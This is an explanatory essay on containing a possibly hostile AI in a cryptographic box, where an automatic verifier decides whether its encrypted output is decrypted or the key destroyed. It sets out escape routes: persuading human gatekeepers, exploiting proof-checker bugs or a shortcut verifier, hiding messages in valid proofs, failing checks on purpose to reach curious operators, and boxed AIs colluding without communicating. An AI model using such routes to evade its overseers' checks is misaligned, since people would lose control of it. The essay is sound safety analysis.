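# Destroying a boxed AI's decryption key unless its output passes an automatic check

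## What is the scheme, and what did the human gatekeeper do before it?

An AI box limits what an AI can send to the outside world. People have proposed such boxes for an AI that might be very capable and whose goals nobody can vouch for. Its operators would cut it off from networks and machinery, ask it questions, and use the answers. In the simplest design, a person called the gatekeeper reads the AI's messages and can decide to release it.

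A cryptographic version of the box does without that reader. The AI runs entirely under encryption, so its output is encrypted too. A fixed program, the verifier, accepts or rejects the output while it is still encrypted. If the verifier accepts, the operators decrypt the output and use it. If it rejects, they destroy the decryption key, the secret number that turns the encrypted output into readable form, so nobody learns what the AI wrote. The scheme derives from Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, although his basic version does not destroy the key after a rejection. The scheme is motivated by a worry about the gatekeeper that is older than the cryptographic proposals.

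### The AI-box experiments

The simplest argument for a human gatekeeper is that a person can always say no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, often heard this argument and replied that a mind far better than a human one would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. Nobody had such a mind to test, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself against people who could not imagine giving in. Yudkowsky's page on the AI-box experiment (2002) describes how two people, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the AI player pays a small forfeit. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20. They agreed in advance only on the two hours and a promise of secrecy. He then wrote fuller rules, which later players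 mostly used as a starting point.

Under these rules the AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the story, but may not offer the other person real money or other real inducements. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may otherwise resist in any way, including by being unreasonable or dropping out of character. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that it has supplied one that works. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a dangerous machine has not lost the game, although a real gatekeeper who did so might have lost everything. In this respect the game is harder for the AI player than the real situation would be for an AI, because a real message can do its damage when somebody reads it, before anyone considers releasing the AI.

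Yudkowsky won both games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he recounts that people then began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he played three more games, winning one and losing two. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has disclosed nothing about his method except that he used no special trick and did not bribe anyone.

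Others took up the game. A LessWrong member called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 and beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic later that year. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) describes that win and another that Tuxedage had as gatekeeper. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that a gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or browse Facebook during the game. Demand was high enough that Tuxedage gave the next two games to the highest bidders, at $300 to play and $750 if the AI won. *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)* (2013) covers those games, the longer of which ran to five hours and 17,000 words. A later win brought Tuxedage's record to three wins and three losses, including two wins in five games as the AI.

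Two more accounts came from players with no money at stake. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes winning while playing a friendly AI desperate to get out. pinkgothic also published the log, in which the two players reconstructed a missing section from memory. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours of typing from separate rooms.

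The AI player won seven of these thirteen games, but the ratio means almost nothing, because the players weren't chosen at random and nobody keeps a list of all the games. In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only convinced advocates of boxing. Tuxedage took whoever paid most, and Datawitch's opponent knew Datawitch well. Two commenters under Datawitch's post mention games they won as gatekeeper, and one wondered how many such unremarkable wins go unreported. In 2013, Tuxedage knew of only two people who had ever won as the AI, out of a great many attempts.

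The secrecy also makes the results harder to interpret. Yudkowsky imposed it so that onlookers could not claim the winning argument would never have worked on them. He had reason to worry about this. When pinkgothic published a log, the most popular comment included that claim, though its writer still found the log convincing. But without a transcript, outsiders cannot rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a gatekeeper who gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI or who was not trying very hard. An outsider did read the log of one of Tuxedage's games and vouch for it, which rules out an invented game but does not reveal the gatekeeper's motives. The gatekeepers also knew that no catastrophe would follow if they gave in. Yudkowsky's two losses both came after the monetary stakes had risen. This may be because people resist harder when they have more to lose, but it fits equally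 well with the money having attracted a different kind of player.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do weaken the argument most people start with, that nothing anyone could type would persuade them to let the AI out. The gatekeeper who faced pinkgothic put the chance of losing at 0%, and Datawitch thought losing was impossible. The AI players' forecasts were no better. Tuxedage estimated a 90% and an 85% chance of winning the two games against paying bidders and lost both. When a reader asked SoundLogic whether letting the AI out still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought it did not, and described something like a phase that the conversation had brought on. A real gatekeeper might also change their mind only after the AI had escaped.

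No actual AI took part in any of these games. Randomised trials such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) test how persuasive real models are. A designer who takes the gatekeeper problem seriously can act without an exact figure. The obvious step is to check the AI's messages automatically before any person reads them.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Encryption scrambles a readable message so that someone with the right key can unscramble it. Public-key encryption uses two keys. The public key, which anyone may have, only scrambles messages. The decryption key unscrambles them and stays with the key holder, the person or institution that has it or can obtain it. In a good scheme, an observer without the decryption key can't tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" with any feasible amount of computing. The scheme has to mix fresh random numbers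 into every encryption to achieve this. Otherwise, the observer could encrypt "yes" with the public key and compare the result with the encrypted message.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the result is also encrypted. In a small example, we encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. We decrypt by taking the seventh power and again keeping the remainder. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. To decrypt 17, we take its seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Someone could do the multiplication without knowing the secret exponent, 7, or seeing the original numbers.

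The miniature is a toy version of RSA, a widely used public-key system. It is far too small to be secure, it uses no randomness, and it can multiply but not add. A fully homomorphic scheme does both, as often as one likes. On single bits, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, multiplication is the logical AND and addition is the exclusive OR, and from these (plus a constant 1) an engineer can build any digital circuit, and so carry out any computation of a fixed length. In symbols, if Enc is encryption, Dec is decryption and Eval is the homomorphic running of a program *f*, then

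Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)

for every input *x*. The cryptographer Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009. Its security rests on the assumption that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time.

Several readers of Christiano's post objected that this hides the data but not the program, although the scheme is meant to hide an AI, which is a program. Christiano replied that a program is also data to an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. So let *f* be the interpreter, and let *x* be the AI's code plus any reference material the operators supply. The computer then runs the interpreter's steps in the open, and an observer learns nothing about the input except its length.

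The AI cannot signal by pausing and resuming, as one commenter suggested it might, because the machine performs the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted values are. An observer could not tell whether the AI was doing anything at all. This uniformity also makes the method slow. In 2010, Christiano optimistically guessed that it would slow the computation by a factor of a couple of billion.

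### Christiano's protocol

The post imagines an AI called Hal that can improve itself and is not known to be safe. Its operators want Hal to write the code for another AI that an automatic test can certify as "friendly", meaning roughly that it will act in humanity's interest. They proceed as follows.

1. They generate a pair of keys, keep the decryption key well away from the machine that will run Hal, and encrypt Hal's code and data with the public key.
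2. They run Hal under encryption for a limited time. Whatever Hal writes to its output channel is encrypted as well.
3. They destroy Hal, before anything examines what it wrote.
4. They run the verifier (Christiano calls it the arbiter) on the encrypted output, still under encryption. It produces an encrypted verdict bit, a single yes or no.
5. They decrypt the verdict bit and nothing else.
6. If the bit is yes, they run the newly certified AI under encryption and decrypt only the message that it produces. If the bit is no, they do nothing.

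When the operators want an answer to a question instead of a new AI, the last step is simply to decrypt the answer. Christiano stressed this use in an edit after readers objected that certifying friendliness might be hopelessly difficult. He agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point, and presented the box as a general way to force all of an AI's output through a filter.

Christiano argues by contradiction that the box holds. Suppose that Hal, while running encrypted, could affect its surroundings in a way that a computer could detect, for instance through the heat or radio waves that the machine gives off. An eavesdropper could then use that effect to tell an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program. But the encryption makes it infeasible to tell the two apart without the key, so Hal has no detectable effect. This reasoning holds however intelligent Hal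 is, provided that the mathematical assumption is true, the programmers have implemented the encryption correctly, and Hal cannot get the decryption key. Any of these conditions can fail, and commenters questioned the implementation in particular, since programmers often make mistakes in cryptographic software. Christiano replied that the system's designers would face an ordinary engineering problem, not the AI's cleverness.

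An ordinary program could do the check without encryption by reading Hal's output, passing it on if it is right and wiping the memory if it is wrong. Some commenters preferred this, arguing that a simple sandbox leaves less room for bugs. Christiano replied that a clever enough program might turn the physical machine into a transmitter or corrupt the environment it runs in, and that encryption blocks such routes without anyone having to list them first. Encryption also helps when the scheme ends in destroying the key, because scrambled output may sit in backups and logs on many machines, and deleting one short key makes all of it unreadable.

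### An example: two prime factors

Suppose the operators want the two prime factors of 8,051. They instruct the AI to write exactly four digits, the smaller factor and then the larger. The verifier splits the digits into two numbers, checks that the smaller comes first, multiplies them, and accepts the output if the product is 8,051.

If the AI writes 8397, the verifier computes 83 × 97 = 8,051 and the verdict bit is yes. The operators decrypt the four digits and have their factors. They have also received nothing *but* the factors, because no other four digits would have passed, and so the AI had no freedom in how to put its answer. If the AI writes 8497, the product is 8,148 and the verdict is no. If it writes 9783, the verdict is again no, even though the factors are right, because they are in the wrong order. That is a false rejection: the verifier has stopped an output that was sound.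 (A false acceptance would be the opposite mistake, in which the verifier passes an output that it was meant to stop.)

Anyone can factor 8,051 on paper, but a real use of the scheme would need a number with hundreds of digits, which is very hard to factor even though multiplying its factors is easy. A larger number also gives the AI more room to send a message. The factors of a 600-digit number have about 600 digits between them, enough to encode some 250 characters of English. An AI could ignore the factoring problem and use that space for a short letter to whoever might read it. The verifier can only multiply and compare, so it would treat the letter as two very large numbers, find the wrong product and return a no.

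In each of these cases, the key holder learns a single bit before deciding whether to decrypt anything further. The AI can always make that bit a no by failing on purpose, but it can make it a yes only by finding the factors.

### What happens to the key after a no

In the basic version of Christiano's protocol, the encrypted letter and the decryption key both still exist after a verdict of no. The key holder has just used the key to decrypt the verdict bit, and only their own restraint keeps them from using it to decrypt the letter too.

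Christiano does mention destroying the key, in a note for readers who are "exceptionally paranoid", but he is concerned about the AI recovering the key, not about the temptations of the people who hold it. Computations that use the key give off faint radiation, and a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might reconstruct the key from that radiation. Shredding the key would guard against this. He would shred it even if the answer is good, so he needs a further cryptographic device to reveal the good answer afterwards.

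Under the strict destruction rule, the key holder first uses the decryption key on the verdict bit alone. If the bit is yes, the key holder decrypts the output. In every other case, including a crash or a missing verdict, the key holder destroys all copies of the key before decrypting anything more. It is unclear who first stated this rule. Neither Christiano's post nor the discussion beneath it contains the rule in this conditional form, so he should not be credited with it, and no explicit statement of it has been found elsewhere. Later work built on the post, including *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), which starts from Christiano's proposal and sets out a plan for an actual box. In a much later comment, Christiano said he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

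The reason for wanting a destruction rule was already clear in the comments of 2010. One commenter set friendliness aside and reworked the protocol for a numerical problem with a checkable answer, much like the factoring case. The operators need the key to read a good answer, so a curious operator could also use it to decrypt a bad one. The commenter thought the remedy would be encryption that opens only the answers that pass the test. Christiano conceded the point about curiosity, and said that it amounted to the AI getting out of the box without even using a text channel. He added that the same problem exists as soon as somebody has designed a dangerous AI, since people may decide to run it. He expected cryptographers to find at least a partial solution one day, by destroying the original key and leaving a restricted key that can decrypt only outputs that pass the verifier.

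His comparison with simply running the AI seems to understate the objection. Running Hal in the open requires somebody to set out to defeat the purpose of the whole project, while the key holder can read a rejected answer just by decrypting it, as they did the verdict bit a minute earlier. The likely contents of a rejected answer also matter. An AI gains nothing by composing a rejected answer with care if it expects the operators not to read it. If it expects them to read it, it can fail the check deliberately to reach them, which in the factoring case would mean leaving out the factors and writing the letter.

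Whoever keeps the key after a rejection is still a gatekeeper. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's game had to hold out against two hours or more of argument, whereas the key holder knows only that the output failed the check. Any temptation comes from wondering what the AI wrote, which is much easier to resist. But a key holder who looks at the rejected output even once is reading messages from a boxed AI, as the gatekeepers did in 2002.

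## Can an automatic verifier do the gatekeeper's job?

Under the destruction rule, a program makes the gatekeeper's decision, so the box is only as safe as that program. If the program wrongly accepts an output, the key is not destroyed, and the operators decrypt the output and read it.

A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* asked why the arbiter, Christiano's name for the verifier, should resist a superintelligent AI any better than a person would. The commenter suggested that the AI might create an abnormal condition in which the arbiter stopped following its programming and let through a message that corrupted whoever read it. Christiano replied that the arbiter is simple, and that the AI can affect it only by sending it a string of bits of an agreed length. The AI no longer exists when the arbiter starts work. He compared the string to a slip of paper that a prisoner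 passes out of a cage to a censor.

His reply covers most of what a verifier needs. The designers must finalize the test before the run, because if they can revise it after an unexpected rejection, they are relying on human judgement again. The test must be simple enough for them to prove how it will behave on every possible input, and Christiano advised against making an arbiter more powerful than its makers can verify. They must also limit the length of the string, which limits how much information the AI can convey if the string passes. Encryption also requires them to decide beforehand how long the check may take, because an encrypted computation cannot stop early or run longer than planned.

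Nobody can persuade such a program, because persuasion works by changing what somebody believes or wants, and the verifier has no beliefs or desires. Datawitch's housemate had about four hours to persuade a person. The verifier keeps nothing from one run to the next and gives the same string the same verdict every time.

An AI can exploit a flaw in the verifier. Suppose the operators want the factors of a 600-digit number, and a programmer has the verifier compare only the last twenty digits of the product because the encrypted computation is very slow. The AI can encode a letter to the operators as digits and submit it as the first factor. As long as that number is odd and doesn't end in 5, the AI can use simple arithmetic to find a second number that makes the last twenty digits of the product correct. The verifier accepts the answer, and the operators decrypt the letter. The programmer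 could have tested the verifier on a billion random wrong answers without seeing one pass.

Christiano accepted that the verifier might wrongly accept an output in this way, but claimed that the output could do nothing worse, such as damage the surrounding system while the verifier examined it. The protection this gives depends on how good a test the designers can write, which varies greatly from task to task.

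### Proofs that a computer can check

Factoring is the easiest case, because the test and the goal are the same. Christiano's follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), gave other examples of tasks with an automatic test, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

In 2010 this was a thought experiment. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

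Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an expression, called a proof term, that has that type. For instance, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying it to a proof of A gives a result of type B, and a program can confirm this by matching types, much as it would check that an addition involves two numbers and not a number and a word. A long proof is a huge expression made of such steps. The kernel is the part of Lean that matches the types. *Lecture 14* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. As long as the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof term or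 why.

This is very close to what the box requires, and AI systems now produce valuable work in this form. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians have long known fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid. The new proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs have Lean versions. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, and it passed three independently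 written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Neither company needed encryption for this, and encryption would have made the check very expensive. If a checker takes one minute in the open, then at the slowdown Christiano guessed in 2010, a couple of billion times, it would take about 3,800 years under encryption. The proofs do settle whether a program with no judgement of its own can vouch for an output that experts badly want. It can, and for a theorem even the verdict bit is worth having, because a yes tells the operators that the theorem is true before they decrypt anything. (They might well stop there, since 73,000 lines leave plenty of room for a message hidden in a valid proof.)

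### When the checker is wrong

The kernel has had bugs, and people working with AI models found several in the summer of 2026. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug is enough to prove any statement.

Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious metaprogram (a program that Lean runs while it assembles a proof) in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers already considered that unsafe. For proofs that might be dishonest, they recommend a separate tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect. Comparator automatically verifies the solutions submitted to Lean's public leaderboard for hard problems.

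Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was bogus, but Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, when the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the definition's parameters before checking them, so an author could hide an invalid expression there. According to Lean's note of 28 July 2026, comparator did not stop this disproof.

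The disproof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, in a version that was one week out of date. nanoda checked the place that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let the hidden expression through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In a 2010 argument, one commenter proposed giving the box several arbiters. If each of two arbiters has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.5, and they share no code, the AI can fool both with probability only 0.25. The commenter added that the AI's chances might be even lower, because a single message has to fool both. Another commenter could not see how anyone would ever know that two arbiters were different enough for the probabilities to multiply. The Collatz episode supports this doubt. One file exploited two unrelated bugs, and a third checker,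 lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for handling such definitions was ported from the kernel.

Still, independent checkers make an attack harder. The current version of nanoda rejected the disproof, and Lean's developers concluded that checking with a second kernel still works, as long as users keep both up to date. Lean's developers (2026) now list at least four kernels in three programming languages and host a site where anyone can submit another, reasoning that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. This is more than enough for the mathematics of November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if several checkers all have unnoticed bugs, and nobody has reason to think that Alpöge and Claude were looking for such bugs.

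The operators of a box are in a worse position than mathematicians. Experts examined the Collatz disproof at once because it was sensational. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction within three days, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The operators of a box would have decrypted the output as soon as two checkers accepted it, before experts could examine it.

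A smaller verifier would help. Lean 4's developers extended its kernel to make it faster. The additions included nested definitions and a shortcut called primitive projections, and the two bugs behind the Collatz disproof were in these features. The designers of a box could leave such features out and accept slower checking. They could also refuse to run any code that the AI supplies and take only the finished proof expression. That would have blocked Hulin's bug, although Lean's August release notes mention other bugs that it would not block. Everything between the AI's string and the verdict also has to be right, even if it lies outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw in how it split strings of text.

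### The statement and what people meant by it

Even a perfect kernel would check only the statement it is given. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's notes on its VP ≠ VNP proof, Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statements in the formal files but cannot confirm that these match the claims in the paper. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought the Riemann proof 98 or 99 percent certain to be correct, but had the same reservation. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes him as advising care that a Lean verification "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving."

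Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's chat that an AI could make a proof look believable by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, since anything follows from them. It could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean takes for granted, and in Rute's view each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A proof can also establish less than was claimed without any trickery. When OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, along with a Lean version, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published result was narrower than the announcement.

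The remedy is for people to write the theorem statement and build it into the verifier, along with a list of permitted axioms, so that the boxed AI supplies only the proof. Anthropic worked roughly this way when Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. By Anthropic's account, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. One line was enough because the theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. To state VP ≠ VNP, people would first have to define arithmetic circuits, their size, and what it means for a family of them to compute something, and a mistake in any of these definitions could result in a different theorem.

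For software, the statement is a specification, an exact description of what the program must do. Suppose the operators ask for a program that sorts lists, which is about as simple as useful software gets, and specify that its output must be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The operators can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but the specification still doesn't limit how long the program takes or what else it does while it runs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes an attack on a file-compression program that its makers had proved correct in Lean. The proofs were correct, but automated testing found two bugs, one in a part of the program that no specification covered and the other in the underlying software that runs Lean programs.

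Most of what people want from a powerful AI has no specification. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) looks for safe ways to use an AI that predicts what would happen under given circumstances. In one of its examples, the AI predicts what a researcher who has just started a project will have found a year later. The prediction could be enormously valuable, but a verifier has nothing to compare it with. The paper also discusses an older example in which a camera guards a diamond. A thief who puts a screen in front of the camera can take the diamond without changing the picture, so checking the picture doesn't show whether the diamond is safe. A verifier in a box is even further removed from what it needs to check, because it receives only a string, and no string can contain the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

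### Could a verifier certify a friendly AI?

The 2010 protocol called for a verifier at the far end of this range, one that could certify a whole AI as friendly. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the scheme would be useful only in a very unlikely situation, where people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it constructed was friendly, but could not build a friendly AI directly.

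The proof methods he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI that started out fairly stupid, and was built by fairly trustworthy people, modified itself a billion times. They could not supply good intentions that were missing at the start. He thought the methods would have to be considerably stronger to work on a finished AI from a hostile source.

Christiano thought it very unlikely that people would learn to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. Perhaps both of them were right, he wrote, "and then we are in trouble." He also thought that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof, and that certifying a friendly AI was probably much easier than finding one. Another commenter illustrated this with a system of equations whose every solution encodes a friendly AI. Researchers may be unable to solve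 the equations, but they can check a solution they are given by plugging it in. When yet another commenter listed the scheme's assumptions, including that a proof of friendliness is easier to check than to produce, Yudkowsky replied that this one was false. He began to write an explanation but gave up because it was too long.

Events have supported Christiano's general point that checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. An AI found a 17-million-line proof that no person could have found or read, and ordinary programs checked it. But a proof can be checked only against a precise statement of what it is meant to prove. People had already written down the Riemann hypothesis, whereas somebody would still have to work out the commenter's equations. Christiano allowed that describing friendliness in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem, and nobody has produced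 an accepted description since. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems to hold for the use Christiano first proposed, but it doesn't rule out more modest ones. One commenter suggested at the time that the operators could ask only for solutions to subproblems that have a secure proof procedure, instead of asking for an entire mind.

### Filters and juries

Operators who can't specify what they want could instead have the verifier reject outputs that look harmful. AI companies already filter what their chatbots write. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that this approach has limits, assuming the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to open. Under that assumption, there can be an AI whose outputs do harm in the long run but which no efficient filter can tell apart from an AI whose outputs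 are innocent. This is true even if the filter may compute for longer than the AI did.

The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that most harmful outputs are undetectable. Existing filters do badly for simpler reasons. Ball and colleagues also took language models that other developers had tuned to answer harmful questions, gave them prompts that had already passed a filter, and ran the same filter on the answers. Depending on the model and the filter, 59% to 90% of the answers passed.

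The theorem doesn't rule out a verifier for factoring or for proofs, because such a verifier doesn't have to recognise harm. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. The factoring verifier works without a definition of a dangerous message, because almost no output can pass it. Operators who want open-ended advice can't restrict the output this tightly, so they face the problem the theorem describes.

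Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes that AIs do the judging. Many superintelligent AIs are kept in separate boxes, where they cannot communicate with people or directly with one another. Each may modify itself, with the others' approval, and submit a proof in ordinary language that it is now aligned with human values. The others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. The largest group whose judgements keep agreeing, which Negozio calls the consistent group, decides by majority what counts as correct. An AI gains reputation for correct judgements and loses it for incorrect ones, and the protocol terminates any AI that the group finds hiding messages in its submissions. An AI leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have verified its proof.

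Negozio compares this to a professor whose students all blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, but liars who haven't conferred probably won't. Similarly, AIs that differ greatly and cannot communicate should be able to agree consistently only on the truth.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because liars can agree without conferring if one lie is more obvious than the rest. A commenter on Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* made this objection in 2010 about a series of boxed AIs. Each could work out that the others were in the same position, and all could settle on the same plan without communicating. In Negozio's protocol every AI wants to get out, so passing flawed proofs that help boxed AIs escape would be an obvious plan. Negozio also assumes that somebody can make the AIs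 different enough, but doesn't say how. If they all learned from much the same text, they might make the same mistakes without any intent to deceive.

The protocol also loses what made the verifier attractive. The judges read arguments in ordinary language and decide whether they are convincing, so a clever enough argument might persuade them. No one can prove in advance how the judges will behave on every possible input.

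### How often will something get through?

A false rejection costs the operators a good answer, but a single false acceptance may be all that a hostile AI needs, and the risk grows with use. Suppose that the verifier wrongly passes a fraction *q* of the bad outputs that it receives. If the runs are independent, the chance that it stops all of *n* bad outputs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore

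1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q*, the chance that the verifier passes a given bad output, is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1% after ten bad outputs, 9.5% after a hundred and 63% after a thousand. To keep that chance below 1% over a thousand bad outputs, the operators need a verifier that wrongly passes only about one in 100,000.

An accepted output may also be less trustworthy than you would expect from *q*. If the AI solves the problem in one run out of a thousand, and the verifier passes one in a thousand of the failures, about half of the accepted outputs are bad. This matters most for hard problems, where real solutions are rare, and those are the problems worth building a box for.

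Both calculations treat *q* as a fixed property of the verifier, as if bad outputs were accidents. But if an AI is looking for a way through and the verifier has a flaw it can find, *q* is close to 1. The verifier that compared only the last twenty digits would accept random digits less than once in 10^20 attempts, so the formula gives a negligible risk for any feasible number of runs, yet an AI that has noticed the shortcut gets its letter through on the first run.

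The number of runs is misleading too. Lean's code is public, and an AI that knows it could run its own copy inside the box and try millions of bogus proofs before writing one to the output channel. The operators would count this as a single attempt. According to the 2010 discussion, the screening must have no false positives at all, because a mind far better than ours would be searching for the pathological cases.

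GPT-5.6 has already helped find both Hulin's bug and the one that Trail of Bits described, in each case for people who wanted to report it. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to reach whatever target people set them. Each reported bug makes the next version of Lean safer, but the operators of a box have to settle on one version before the run, and the AI inside may be better at finding flaws than anyone who has examined that version. A program that only multiplies two numbers and compares the result may have no flaws left to find. It would be rash to assume the same of a full proof checker, given how many bugs turned up in Lean in a single summer.

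## Can the destruction rule be built into the cryptography?

Even if the verifier is flawless, somebody still holds a key that decrypts both the verdict bit and the output. Putting the verdict under a second key and giving the key holder only that one doesn't solve this. The verifier works on data encrypted under the first key, so its verdict is encrypted under the first key too. To convert the verdict to the second key, the machine needs a copy of the first key encrypted under the second, and anyone who has the second key can decrypt that copy.

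Another idea is to change what the key holder decrypts. While everything is still encrypted, the verifier can multiply each digit of the output by the verdict, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. In the factoring example, a passing output of 8397 stays 8397, and a failing output of 8497 becomes 0000. The key holder decrypts only this masked result. In a comment under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano described a similar scheme in which the arbiter destroys the AI's original message and publishes a transformed version for the operators to decrypt. But the original encrypted output may survive on the disks of the machine that ran the AI, and the key can decrypt any surviving copy.

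The remedy is to destroy the full key before the AI runs. The operators would keep only a restricted key, which can open the masked result and nothing else, so after a rejection they would have no decision to make. This gets around the commitment problem, which is that a promise that is best to make in advance may be one its maker prefers to break later. When the operators give up the full key, the AI has not written anything yet, and there is nothing to be curious about. They must also give up every unencrypted copy of the AI, because anyone who has one can run it in the open. (Outsiders may want evidence that the key is really gone, which is a separate difficulty.)

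### Christiano's "gimped" key

The restricted key Christiano expected in 2010, which he called a "gimped private key", was the same idea, but he was undecided about whether it could work. The commenter who had worried about curious operators asked whether the key was part of the encryption scheme or something he hoped for. Christiano replied that it was not part of the scheme, but he had high confidence that smart people could work it out if they found the problem interesting.

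Another commenter did not see how anyone could destroy all copies of the key and still expect to decrypt the answer. Christiano conceded that this was probably impossible on ordinary computers, but he thought he had reasonably good evidence that quantum computers could do it.

The second commenter was referring to a theorem that Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 about obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that people can run it but can't work out what is inside. Christiano agreed that obfuscation would be enough. The operators would write a program that contains the decryption key, checks an output, and decrypts it only if it passes. They would then obfuscate the program and destroy every other copy of the key. Homomorphic encryption isn't enough alone, because a program run under it gives encrypted results, whereas an obfuscated program gives readable ones. The theorem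 showed that no method can obfuscate every program perfectly, but as Christiano pointed out, it left open whether some method could obfuscate this one.

Christiano returned to the subject in 2018 or later, when replying to a reader who mentioned the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors. By then cryptographers had credible proposals for a weaker kind of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which offered a plausible way to build the restricted key. Christiano wrote that it would be a more natural tool for the box than homomorphic encryption, though "bound to be even less competitive". In the same comment, he said he no longer endorsed the scheme.

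### Functional encryption

A reader of Christiano's post also suggested functional encryption. With ordinary encryption, a key opens either the whole message or none of it. In functional encryption, somebody with a master key can issue a *function key* for a chosen function *f*. Anyone can then apply the function key to an encryption of *x* to learn *f*(*x*), but they learn nothing else about *x*:

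Dec(key for *f*, Enc(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

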